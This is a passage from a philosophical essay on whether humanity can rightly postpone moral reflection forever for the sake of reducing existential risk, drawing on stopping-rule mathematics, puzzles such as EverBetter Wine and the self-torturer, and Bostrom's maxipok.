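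Proofreading works in the same way as the risk that falls by 1% of itself each year. Suppose a manuscript has about 100 misprints, each reading has a one-half chance of catching each remaining misprint, and a reading is worth the effort only if it should catch more than one misprint. The first reading should catch 50, the second 25, and so on down to a seventh, which should catch 0.78, so the best plan is to stop after six. Because the expected catch shrinks every time, no later reading would make up for a poor one now. Both of the risk curves above have this property, so for them it is enough to check the next year.

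*On optimality of one-bug-look-ahead policies for a software testing model* (2007) re-examines a published rule for releasing software that looks ahead only as far as the next bug. The paper gives a counterexample in which the rule isn't optimal, and shows that the rule is optimal in a weaker sense under a form of the monotone condition.

The rule can also fail when never stopping is a relevant option. In two problems mentioned in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, following it means always going on and receiving nothing, so the chapter calls it "the worst of all stopping rules" there. Similarly, if delay is free, following the rule postpones reflection for ever. No best plan exists in such cases, so the guarantee that going on is right no longer applies. In another problem, stopping at stage n yields 1/(n + 1) and never stopping yields 2, but following the rule means stopping immediately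 and receiving 1. Reflection presents a similar problem if it adds little and risk returns when safety work stops. Waiting another year then brings no gain, although never reflecting would be better than reflecting now or a year later. The remedy in both kinds of problem is to compare stopping with going on for ever as well as with going on for one more stage.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out any danger that builds up during the wait, which matters when the delayed step would itself reduce that danger. The closest published model of that case, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 post by Binder, covers the choice of when to switch on a superintelligent system that might kill everyone but would otherwise protect people from other threats. Each year of waiting makes the system safer but also exposes humanity to a background risk of extinction. The best launch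 date is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the level of the background risk.

If launch risk falls by 10% of itself each year and background risk is 0.1% a year, Binder's formula puts the largest launch risk worth taking at about 1%. Binder adds that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should always launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, because waiting forever means certain extinction. The same reasoning would apply to reflection if some yearly danger persisted until people had reflected, for example because they needed to agree on better aims before they could build a safer world. Postponing reflection forever for safety's sake would then guarantee the catastrophe. A footnote in the post adds that the test is only local, since safety might start improving faster again after a long enough wait.

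Binder's model also allows for different decision-makers. A government that fears being destroyed in a nuclear war has a higher background risk to escape than humanity as a whole, so it would launch sooner and accept more danger. A new safety technique could even raise the total risk by making a launch look acceptable to such a government while it was still a bad bet for everyone else. The stopping point in our model assumes that humanity decides together, but some groups may not wait for the date that is best for everyone.

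The model also assumes that R(t) is known, but people would have to guess which curve they were on. Suppose they are 99% sure that risk falls by 1% of itself each year and think there is a 1% chance that progress slows, with R(t) = 10% / (1 + 0.01t). After the first couple of thousand years, nearly all the expected gain from further work comes from the unlikely curve, and that gain stays above one in a billion for about 9,900 years. So a 1% doubt makes the wait seven times as long. They would probably stop much sooner if they could find out which curve they were on. After 1,400 years, the remaining risk would be about one in ten million on one curve and 0.7% on the other. But no catastrophe would have happened yet on either curve, so they could learn very little from having survived. They would need to understand the particular dangers well enough to know whether any were left.

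That makes early research into risk more valuable than a year-by-year test suggests. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example of estimating a rate from observations that each carry a small penalty. If you look only one or two observations ahead, taking none seems best. But taking one and then deciding whether to stop or continue to the forty-first does better, because the first result can show whether the others are worth taking.

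A commenter on Bostrom's forum post *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"* (P(doom) is the probability that AI kills everyone) objects that his launch model leads to an infinite regress. If the model recommends a three-year delay now, the commenter argues, it will recommend three years again next year, because the people then alive will still have 40 years to live on average. That would be right if the launch risk stayed the same, but the delay is for making the launch safer. After a year of progress, less work remains, so the recommended wait is shorter, though estimates of the risk can also go back up.

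The regress does appear if people keep finding dangers they had missed. In our model, a century of safety work cuts the risk from 10% to 3.7% and leaves about 1,275 years to wait. If someone then discovers a neglected danger that raises the estimate back to 10%, the wait returns to 1,375 years. One such discovery each century would keep reflection more than a thousand years away for as long as the discoveries continued. But people who expected these discoveries to continue would have to include the undiscovered dangers in their estimate from the start. R(t) would then hardly fall from year to year, so by the model's own test they would gain little by waiting.

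Finally, the model counts lost time as the only loss from delay. It assumes that humanity will be as willing and able to reflect after 100,000 years of safety work as it is now, and that nobody will have settled the future in the meantime. Any yearly chance of losing the opportunity to reflect adds to c, and "Whether reflection can wait without loss" reruns the model with a yearly chance of lock-in.

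## Known puzzles about postponing a good for ever

When delay loses nothing and existential risk keeps falling, humanity has no best year to start reflecting. Economists ran into the same problem in the 1960s while working out how much a country should save. Philosophers later found simpler examples and disagree about what a sensible person should do in them.

### Savings that nobody spends

A country that saves more consumes less now and can consume more later. Koopmans (1965), in *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, looked for the pattern of saving that would give the greatest total welfare over an endless future. He added up the welfare of a typical person at each date, using a discount rate to set how much later dates counted. He found a best pattern when the rate was zero or positive, but none when it was negative, which made later welfare count for more. There was also no best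 pattern at a zero rate once he gave weight to the size of a growing population.

Suppose a country of one million people, growing by 2% a year, consumes as much as it can sustain for ever. This week everyone gives up one loaf of bread. In Koopmans's model, the savings grow as fast as the population, so any one later generation can eat an extra loaf each. After 35 years two million people could have a loaf, and after 70 years four million. If every person counts equally, waiting is always better, so a country that always chooses the better option never eats the loaves.

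Longtermists who count everyone equally, whenever they live, therefore face this problem in a way that someone who looks only at average welfare does not. Koopmans responded by asking whether people should adjust their preferences to their opportunities. An economist commenting in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the volume that printed Koopmans's paper, summarised him as concluding that an open-ended future limits preferences, since some of them leave nothing to maximise. The problem goes away if the future is finite. But it would be odd to decide that later people matter less because the sums have no answer otherwise.

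### Wine that always improves

In a 1983 paper on maximising expected value, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), John Pollock imagined "a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which continues to get better forever", and asked when to drink it.

Suppose the drinker will live for ever, and that after n years the wine is worth 100 × n/(n + 1) points of enjoyment. It is worth 50 points after one year, 90 after nine and 99 after 99. Waiting one more year always adds something, though after a century it adds only about a hundredth of a point. So the drinker waits every year, never opens the bottle and gets nothing from it, which is worse than opening it after one year.

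Suppose instead that the wine gains one point every year without limit. Again there is no best year to open it, but choosing a year is harder. In the earlier version, a drinker who opens the bottle after 999 years gives up less than a tenth of a point compared with any later date. Here there is no limit to how much more he could have had by waiting. For example, he could have had a million points by waiting a million years.

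Postponing reflection when delay is free is like the version of the puzzle with a ceiling, because safety work can only remove the risk that exists. If existential risk starts at 10%, safety work can reduce it by at most 10 percentage points. Endless safety work would still mean never reflecting, but people who stopped after a sensible time would lose very little.

### Charity for later

Landesman (1995) applied the puzzle to altruists in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, and Clark (2012) sets it out in *Paradoxes from A to Z*. You put money in a trust that will fight famine and poverty when it ends, and the money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. If the world continues for ever, ending the trust later would always help more people, but never ending it would help nobody.

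A choice can have no best option even when the amount of good is finite. *Landesman Reviews Vallentyne* (1995) gives the example of a buyer who will pay any price you name for your used car, as long as it is less than $1,000. Whatever price you name, you could have named a slightly higher one. The paper under review, by Peter Vallentyne, proposes that when futures never end, one action is better than another if, after some date, the total good it has produced stays ahead for ever. Landesman thinks this is promising but doesn't solve the problem of when to end a trust. A trust that ends in 2200 comes out ahead of one that ends in 2100, and one that ends in 2300 ahead of both, so no end date is best.

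*Should we let people starve* (Moller 2006) uses more realistic assumptions. It assumes that future deaths matter as much as present ones, that poor countries will go on having people whom cheap aid could save, that aid will get cheaper, and that invested money will grow. A donor with $100 today can then save more people by investing it and giving later. Moller adds that waiting may suit the donor too. Someone with a million dollars could buy a mansion that will rise in value, live in it for 30 years and leave the proceeds to charity.

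Moller considers the worry that his argument for delaying aid would postpone it indefinitely, and gives three reasons why it might not. Preventable deaths may largely end within a few centuries, leaving nobody for the money to save. A trust meant to pay out in a thousand years may never reach the needy. And a cautious donor may prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 201. Moller still grants that his argument might in principle imply indefinite delay.

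The risk of losing a good while waiting can create a best time to use it where there was none. If Pollock's wine gains a point of value a year but the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each year, its expected value after n years is n × 0.99^n. This peaks at about 100 years, so the drinker should open the bottle then.

### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a case with a finite number of steps, which White (2017) quotes at length. A man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little between neighbouring settings that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may stay where he is or go up by one, and he gets $10,000 for going up. He can never go back down, though at the start of each week he can try all the settings before returning to his current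 one.

Each week, turning the device up one setting looks right to the self-torturer, because he gains $10,000 for a change he can't feel. By the end he has $10 million and is in agony. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) notes that at the highest setting he would pay any amount to be rid of the device, and he knows this from the first week. White compares the case to eating doughnuts, since one today is pleasant and does negligible harm, and the same is true of one tomorrow.

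The man's preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. So he can't rank the settings from worst to best, and it may be a mistake to look for a single best one. But many settings in between are clearly better than both ends, since they give him a lot of money and little or no pain, and his mistake is to go past all of them.

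### No best date, or a missed one

These puzzles differ in what goes wrong. Pollock's drinker has no best date, because every date has a better one after it. The same is true of Landesman's trustee and of Koopmans's country when everyone counts equally. The self-torturer has good places to stop but passes them one small step at a time. Moller's donors would be in a similar position if aid stopped being useful after three centuries and their descendants kept investing out of habit.

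The postponement argument can fail in either way, depending on what we lose by waiting. If we lose nothing, as on a strict reading of maxipok, and the risk keeps falling for ever, there is no best date to begin moral reflection.

If each year of delay loses even one part in a billion, there is a best date to stop waiting, which is about 1,400 years away if existential risk is 1% lower each year than the year before. People might miss that date. They could easily treat so small a loss as zero, as the self-torturer treats each rise in the current, and keep finding reasons to wait. Unlike him, they could avoid this with arithmetic, because nobody disputes how lost years add up, whereas he can't calculate how much an unfelt increase in current matters.

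If risk returns as soon as safety work stops, the best time to start moral reflection is either today or never. If it is today, people who compare safety with reflection one year at a time will still postpone reflection every year.

### Choosing a whole plan

Quinn advised the self-torturer to pick an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* explains why this conflicts with the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, on which a person shouldn't give up something he would prefer to get, all things considered. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 200. When he gets there, he prefers 201, which is still available, so on this theory he must go on. The same happens at 201.

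The advice works well for reflection if delay causes some loss. People can compare plans for every possible starting date and choose the one with the smallest total loss. When that date comes, they have no reason to break the plan.

If nothing is lost by delay, comparing whole plans rules out never reflecting, which comparing one year with the next does not. But it doesn't pick a starting date, and when any chosen date arrives, waiting another year will look better. Suppose people plan to start after 1,000 years, and the risk falls by 1% of its current level each year. The remaining risk is then about four in a million, and another year's work would remove about four in 100 million. On Bostrom's lower figure of 10^16 future lives, that is about 400 million lives in expectation. To keep to the plan, people would have to turn down this gain, and the reasoning that led them to put safety first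 gives them no reason to.

### Binding oneself to a date

One response is to bind oneself in advance to stop at some point. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended this kind of commitment in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). In their best-known example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve may take as many as she likes, but she loses her place in Eden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any particular piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. Yet if she reasons like this about every piece, she loses Eden. If Eve can commit herself in advance to some finite number, she should, even though no number is best. They conclude that binding commitments can save even perfectly rational people from certain loss.

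Their argument would justify humanity in setting a date for reflection, if humanity could bind itself to one. Any reasonable date is better than never, so nobody needs to prove that the chosen date is best. But if one generation writes a date into law, its successors can repeal the law, and they will have the same reasons to wait.

*The Philanthropist's Paradox*, a forum post about charitable investment, shows how people can come to resent such a commitment. A donor cares only about people who exist at the time he makes a decision. In 2017 he binds himself to give his money away in 2067, when it will have doubled and some of those people will still be alive. By 2067 other people have been born who count as much to him as the survivors from 2017, so he would rather invest for another 50 years. If he hadn't bound himself, he would have postponed the gift again and again until everyone he first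 wanted to help was dead.

Someone who counts all generations equally doesn't change her mind for that reason, but she might learn something new. If people fixed the start of reflection for the year 3000 and then discovered a new danger in 2999, keeping to the date could be reckless. If they allowed an exception whenever more safety work seemed worthwhile, they would be choosing again every year, and the commitment would have no effect. They could instead commit to a test, such as starting reflection once a year of safety work is expected to cut the risk by less than one part in a million. This test adapts to new dangers, but it also gives anyone who wants more delay a reason to overestimate the remaining risk. The section "Whether reflection can wait without loss" covers another possibility, a treaty clause that ends the delay unless people vote to renew it.

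### A goal with a vague end point

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum has a different answer to Quinn. The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009) reported on his talk presenting an early version, written with Diana Raffman. They published their account in 2012 as *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. They argue that many worthwhile aims have no exact point at which one has failed. Someone who is writing a book can take any one afternoon off without giving up the book. But if she takes every afternoon off, she never writes it, and she has acted irrationally even if no single afternoon was the mistake. Likewise, the self-torturer aims both to get rich and to live without much pain. He may go up by one setting on many occasions, as long as he stops somewhere that leaves him both.

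Tenenbaum and Raffman's account suits Ord's plan quite well, since he gives no exact level of existential risk at which reflection should begin and their account doesn't require one. On their account, humanity may always spend one more year on safety work, but if it never reflects, it has failed at something it set out to do.

A person who wants to write a book can look back on a year of empty afternoons and worry, because she is the one who will be left without a book. When each afternoon belongs to a different generation, each can correctly claim that its own delay did no harm, and no one is left at the end to regret the whole series. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account shows why the series is a failure, but it gives no particular generation a reason to stop delaying. It would help more if people thought of humanity's reflection as a project they had already joined, because putting it off would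 then count as neglecting their own work.

### A date that is good enough

Clark's answer to Landesman is to satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best. He thinks the date that stands out for the trust is when the fund becomes big enough to end poverty altogether, which will eventually happen because the fund grows faster than the cost of ending poverty. If the fund started at a thousandth of that cost, and grew by 3% a year while the cost grew by 2%, this would take about 710 years. The trustees could do still more good by waiting longer, but spending the money then would achieve the trust's purpose.

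Schmidtz (1992) distinguishes satisficing from a kind of optimising that resembles it. Someone who stops looking for a better house because more searching isn't worth the effort is still trying to do as well as possible, taking effort into account. People who start moral reflection when the harm from delay exceeds the gain in safety are optimising in the same way. They are satisficing if delay has no downside and waiting would bring a real improvement, but they decide they can do without it.

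How long they must wait depends on how much they are willing to give up and how fast the risk falls. The dates below are the earliest that leave no more than a given amount of risk, assuming that the risk starts at 10% and nothing is lost by the delay itself.

| Remaining risk that people accept | If risk falls 1% of itself each year | If risk after t years is 10% / (1 + 0.01t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 years | 900 years |
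| 1 in 10,000 | 690 years | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,150 years | 10 million years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1,800 years | 10 billion years |

Because the risk can't fall below zero, someone who stops waiting when it reaches 1 in 10,000 loses at most one ten-thousandth of the future's value compared with any longer wait. That loss is acceptable for most purposes, but on Bostrom's lower estimate it amounts to 10^12 lives, and his case for existential risk reduction depends on not dismissing small fractions of a vast future. A longtermist who accepts this loss as good enough has to explain why a trillion expected lives outweigh other good causes today but don't justify further delay later.

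Clark's landmark date avoids some of this awkwardness because the trust's purpose can be completed. Existential security could be a similar landmark if it meant a fixed, low level of risk. But Ord also describes it as cutting total risk by as many percentage points as possible, and that goal has no point of completion.

### Trusting the next generation to act

In all the puzzles so far except Quinn's, people wait because waiting makes the result better. Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox (2013) shows that a good can be postponed for ever even when waiting gains nothing. It concerns a computer program whose goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. At each moment the program can press the button or leave it to its successor, which has the same goal and reasons in the same way. The program leaves it if it can prove that the button will be pressed later. The successor will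 act only on a proof that its action leads to the button being pressed, and the program accepts its successor's proofs as correct. So the program concludes that the button will be pressed and does nothing. Every successor reasons the same way, so no program ever presses the button.

Yudkowsky meant this as a problem for AI systems that build or modify other AI systems. Part of the flaw is technical, since a theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a formal system of the usual kind that endorses all its own proofs can prove anything, including falsehoods. But the mistake is easy to see without the logic, because each program's confidence rests on its successor's confidence and never on a decision to press the button.

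Generations could leave reflection to one another in the same way. Each might trust its descendants to be wise enough to reflect, and those descendants would trust theirs. Whether this trust is justified depends on how later generations' circumstances will differ. If existential risk is falling and postponing reflection loses something of value, their circumstances will differ. People 1,400 years from now would gain much less from another year of safety work, so today's generation can expect them to stop for reasons that don't yet apply. If the risk always comes back when the work stops, the next generation will face the same choice, and a generation that decides to wait has good evidence that its successors will also wait.

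Moller suggests that if every generation invested its aid and left it to the poor of the next, there might be a "revolving-door effect", with each generation's needy living on its predecessors' gifts. Every generation after the first would then receive aid, even though every generation postpones giving it. This works because each generation passes on the good itself. Under the postponement argument, a generation passes on a safer world but leaves the reflection undone. To match Moller's case, each generation would have to do some of the reflecting and pass on the results.

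## Whether endless delay would itself be an existential catastrophe

If every generation passes on a safer world but none reflects on morality, humanity may end up with only a small part of the value it could have had. Someone who accepts maxipok could reply that this would be an existential catastrophe, because the term covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Maxipok would then rule out endless delay, and the postponement argument would fail by its own standard. Whether this reply works depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe.

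### Which kind of catastrophe it would be

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes by how they relate to technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it |
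| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good |

A civilisation that has made itself safe and always puts off reflection for another year isn't extinct. It would count as stagnant if it kept itself safe by banning powerful new technology for ever, whatever it thought about ethics. But Bostrom requires only that a mature civilisation be able to develop and deploy its technology quickly if it chose to. A civilisation that could settle the galaxy but stays at home until it has reflected has therefore not stagnated in his sense. It hasn't suffered subsequent ruination either, since nothing has ruined its prospects.

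Endless delay most closely fits what Bostrom calls unconsummated realisation, a type of flawed realisation in which humanity has mature technology but fails to put it to good use. One of his examples is a rich world of machines without consciousness, where arguably nobody is left to enjoy the wealth. Another is a world with vast numbers of happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient of the best future. A civilisation that never asked what those ingredients were could easily miss one.

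An outcome counts as flawed realisation only if it is both dismal and irremediable. Bostrom calls an outcome dismal if humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and irremediable if nobody could feasibly put it right later. A civilisation that keeps postponing reflection can put things right next year by starting to reflect, and this stays true every year. Its whole history may contain little of the possible value, yet the loss may not become irreparable until the very end.

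Bostrom first defines existential risk as threatening the permanent and drastic "destruction" of humanity's potential, and a few pages later as threatening the "failure" of intelligent life to realise it. A civilisation that always postpones reflection fails to realise its potential without destroying it, so the reply to the postponement argument depends on the second wording. It also requires a very long delay, because Bostrom counts even several million years as "brief" when judging whether a future is flawed.

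### How much loss is drastic

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several definitions and prefers one based on expected value. It counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently reduces the expected value of humanity's future by a large fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would remove. She admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests that 90% would do but 50% would also be reasonable.

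Suppose that humanity would otherwise certainly reflect, and that reflection would make the future g times as good. Never reflecting then loses a share 1 − 1/g of the future's possible value. This is a catastrophe on the 90% threshold only if reflection would make the future more than ten times as good, and on the 50% threshold only if it would make it more than twice as good. If reflection would make the future 20% better, never reflecting loses a sixth of the possible value, which isn't a catastrophe on either threshold. Someone who followed maxipok strictly would then accept that loss for ever to remove the last one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. The reply therefore helps only people who already think reflection is worth a great deal (see "What reflection adds to the value of a surviving future").

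Using expected value does solve the problem with "irremediably". Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. The best future is still possible, but she thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe because much worse futures have become so much more likely. Likewise, a civilisation that could reflect at any time, but has only a 1% chance of ever doing so, has lost nearly all the value it could have expected from reflection.

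Her definition raises a new difficulty because it applies to events. Greaves gives the example of humanity never settling another planet. The first lasting settlement might be called an event, but never settling is "a non-event in the literal sense", so it might not count as a catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post on these definitions, also raises the question of whether the catastrophe has to be a specific event. Never reflecting is a non-event too, and as long as people expect their descendants to reflect, postponing it for any single year removes little expected value. A generation adopting a constitution that made later reflection very unlikely would fit the definition better, since Greaves allows that an event can be a catastrophe if it greatly lowers the chance of something good.

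Whether losing the chance to reflect counts as a catastrophe also depends on how likely reflection was beforehand. Suppose humanity is certain to survive, and its future is worth 100 units with reflection and 5 without. If the chance that humanity will reflect is 90%, the expected value is 90.5 units. An event that ruled out reflection would reduce this to 5, a loss of about 94%, which is a catastrophe on either threshold. Now suppose that after thousands of years of postponement the chance has fallen to 5%. The expected value is then 9.75 units, and ruling out reflection would lose about 49% of it, which is too little to count as a catastrophe on either threshold.

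Starting to reflect in the second case would raise the expected value about tenfold. Greaves discusses calling such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggested for the opposite of an existential catastrophe. So the more used a civilisation gets to postponing reflection, the less its failure to reflect looks like a catastrophe, and the more reflection looks like unexpected good fortune. People who only try to avoid catastrophes could therefore lose their reason to start reflecting when the habit of delay is strongest. People who maximise expected value would still have a reason to start, because they count the 90-unit gain whatever it is called.

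### The same choice inside the rule

Suppose we settle these questions in favour of the reply and agree that never reflecting is an existential catastrophe. An OK outcome then requires humanity both to avoid all the other catastrophes and to reflect at some point. If p is the chance of avoiding the others and q is the chance that a humanity which avoids them will reflect, then

probability of an OK outcome = p × q.

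With p at 90% and q at 80%, the probability is 72%. Raising p by one percentage point increases it to 72.8%, while raising q by one point increases it to 72.9%. Maxipok now favours whichever kind of work raises the product more, instead of favouring safety over reflection in general. People have to estimate which kind that is for each year's work, just as they had to compare risk with delay before.

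This version of maxipok does rule out endless delay. If people plan never to reflect, q is zero, so the probability of an OK outcome is zero however safe they are, which makes never reflecting as bad as certain extinction by this measure.

But it doesn't tell people when to start. If waiting another year removes a little more risk and makes reflection no less likely, p rises and q stays the same, so waiting is better. The same is true every year after that, so every starting date is worse than a later one, yet never starting is worst of all. Pollock's drinker had the same problem with the wine. There is a best date only if waiting lowers q. The chance of missing the opportunity to reflect then replaces the cost of delay in the earlier model, and "Whether reflection can wait without loss" discusses how large that chance might be.

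A broad definition of catastrophe can also obscure the choice between safety and reflection. If existential security means safety from every drastic loss of value, and never reflecting is such a loss, humanity isn't secure until it can count on reflecting. Ord's second phase then becomes a condition for finishing his first, so "safety first, reflection second" no longer describes an order. An essay comparing work on reflection with work on preventing extinction uses the term "extinction security" for a similar reason, because existential security, taken literally, would also require avoiding losses from moral stagnation and bad decision-making.

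The narrower term, "extinction security", makes it possible to ask which kind of work should come first, but it leaves out catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent tyranny. Anyone comparing extinction security with reflection must decide where work against tyranny belongs, and the answer could change which side looks more urgent.

### Safety for the sake of reflection

Bostrom also argues for preventing existential catastrophes because humanity may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best future. This argument doesn't rest on counting future lives. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, there would still be an existential risk, because the future they chose might be dismally flawed.

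Bostrom concludes that it is worth preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He wants humanity to gain much greater knowledge, sounder judgement, a much better ability to solve global coordination problems, and far more technology and resources, without its values being corrupted along the way. This requires preventing existential catastrophes, because nobody can recognise or choose anything better after extinction.

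Part of the argument for putting safety first is that people can reflect later. But that chance has value only if someone might use it. Suppose that a safe future is worth 100 units with reflection and 40 without. Cutting existential risk by one in a million is then worth 100 millionths of a unit if reflection will follow, and 40 millionths if it won't. People who use the higher figure to justify safety work can't consistently plan to postpone reflection forever. Safety would still be very valuable at the lower figure, since Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives doesn't depend on anyone reflecting. So this reason for safety weakens the argument for endless delay but doesn't refute it.

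In a footnote, Bostrom stresses the need for "continued philosophical deliberation" and for conditions that would help humanity eventually find the truth about central moral questions, while avoiding irreversible mistakes in the meantime. He doesn't describe this deliberation as something to put off until the world is safe, and the better judgement he hopes for would also help people deal with dangers. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who values the future of humanity as a shared project that includes the search for philosophical understanding. On Adams's view, a civilisation that survived but gave up this search would have abandoned part of the project.

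Bostrom also argues that lasting a long time isn't enough. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air that will soon run out of fuel. A rocket is in a fairly sustainable state on its launch pad or travelling through space, but one in flight should burn enough fuel to escape Earth's gravity, not save fuel to hover for longer. A civilisation that does safety work for ever is more like a rocket that stays on the launch pad for endless checks. However, Bostrom sets no deadline. He says we should maximise the chance that humanity will "someday" reach technological maturity without a dismal and irremediable flaw, which allows any finite delay.

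### Whether maxipok can be false

Endless delay might just show that maxipok is a bad rule. How much this matters depends on what kind of rule it is. Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb "at best" and says it isn't a principle of absolute validity. He recommends using it to set priorities, provided that work on existential safety does many orders of magnitude more good than the alternatives. That condition could hold today and fail later, as it would within about 1,400 years in the earlier model where risk falls by 1% of its current level each year. Someone who uses maxipok as a rule of thumb could drop it then without having been wrong to follow it before.

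Bostrom also distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Extinction could happen whatever we do, so under maximin we would choose whatever is best if the end is near, and do neither safety work nor long reflection. Maxipok avoids this by taking probabilities into account, but that is also why another tiny cut in risk can always seem worth making.

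MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, argue that maxipok is mistaken because people can also make lasting improvements to futures without a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects to their phrase "if Maxipok is false" because he thinks a heuristic can't be true or false. He says that a heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, and that we should judge it by how often it gives good ones compared with other heuristics people might have used. He does think a claim he calls strong maxipok can be false, and he has argued against it himself. It holds that pretty much everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle.

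The full paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, replaces the maxipok rule with a claim that can be true or false. The claim is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best if we count only the value it adds by changing the probability of existential catastrophe. For illustration, "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible gain, and "close to near-best" 88%. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the paper makes this replacement explicit, but he doubts that he would have accepted the new version even when he broadly agreed with maxipok. He thinks that showing that better actions exist isn't enough, and that people would need practical guidance on finding them before they gave up the heuristic.

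He seems right about what Bostrom wrote in 2013, but his reading doesn't help the postponement argument. If maxipok is only a rule of thumb, it can't show that safety should always come before reflection, because endless delay may be one of the cases where it gives the wrong answer. The reply that maxipok forbids endless delay is also weaker, because a rule with exceptions can't strictly forbid anything.

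The two sides also disagree about how the value of possible futures is likely to be distributed. Bostrom, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, says that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this pattern Dichotomy and reject it. Cotton-Barratt also finds the strict version implausible but is more sympathetic to a weaker one. He suggests that most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave futures less than 10% as good as those without lock-in, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes.

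If he is right, a ruler who permanently prevented humanity from reflecting would probably cause an existential catastrophe even on Greaves's 90% threshold, and maxipok would give people a strong reason to stop the ruler. But a civilisation that postpones reflection one year at a time isn't locked in, because it can still choose to reflect. His claim would apply to it only if postponing became such a fixed habit that people were extremely unlikely ever to break it.

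## What reflection adds to the value of a surviving future

Bostrom's figures for the value of a small cut in existential risk are enormous because he multiplies the cut by the size of the future. The same multiplication applies to anything that makes the whole future slightly better. Moral reflection might do that, so work on risk may not be the only work with stakes that large.

### Why the size of the future cancels out

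Let P be the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. If the future after a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, then

expected value = P × K.

Safety work raises P, and reflection raises K. Raising P by an amount ΔP adds ΔP × K. Raising K by a proportion g adds g × P × K. Safety work therefore does more good when

ΔP × K > g × P × K,

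which simplifies to ΔP / P > g. K has dropped out, so the comparison comes out the same for a small future and a vast one.

On Bostrom's lower figure of 10^16 lives, cutting existential risk by one in 10^8 gains 10^8 lives in expectation. If survival is nearly certain, making each of those 10^16 lives better by one part in 10^8 adds the same value. On his higher figure of 10^52 lives, both gains grow to the equivalent of 10^44 lives. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) reach a similar conclusion about extinction in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models*.

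The cancelling works only if the improvement lasts as long as the future does. If reflection improved only the first thousand years of a billion-year future, it would gain a millionth as much as if the improvement had lasted. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised this worry in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025). He said that extinction is permanent, whereas improvements to values and institutions could easily fade unless something locks them in. He added that the case for preventing extinction also needs a kind of permanence, because surviving this century matters much more if humanity is stable afterwards.

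Someone who shares Mogensen's worry has no reason to follow maxipok either. If the effects of everything except extinction fade, then so do the effects of a worldwide tyranny, which counts as an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that such a sceptic should follow the narrower rule of maximising the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

If improvements can last, as much is at stake in moral reflection as in safety. But as long as humanity will reflect eventually, starting a year sooner may be worth only about one part in a billion of the future's value.

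### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's answer

The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised a similar objection to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but denied that this is strong evidence that reducing existential risk is the best way to fulfil it. A much broader class of actions could affect that potential, and Bostrom's argument doesn't favour any one of them. Beckstead called lasting effects on that potential "trajectory changes" and counted preventing extinction as one. MacAskill later narrowed the term to changes in how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs, which is the sense used below.

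Bostrom wrote a reply to Beckstead the same year. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes him as suggesting that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, many decent civilisations that survive would keep improving until they were close to the best they could be. If so, K is already near its maximum, and work to raise it gains little.

A civilisation could hardly approach the best future without working out what that future would be, so Bostrom's suggestion seems to assume that survivors will reflect at some point. His suggestion supports leaving reflection to later generations only if they don't also leave it to others. Even a generation that did reflect might not act on its conclusions. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who learns what is morally valuable and doesn't care, or who avoids learning it so that he can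 keep his current aims.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

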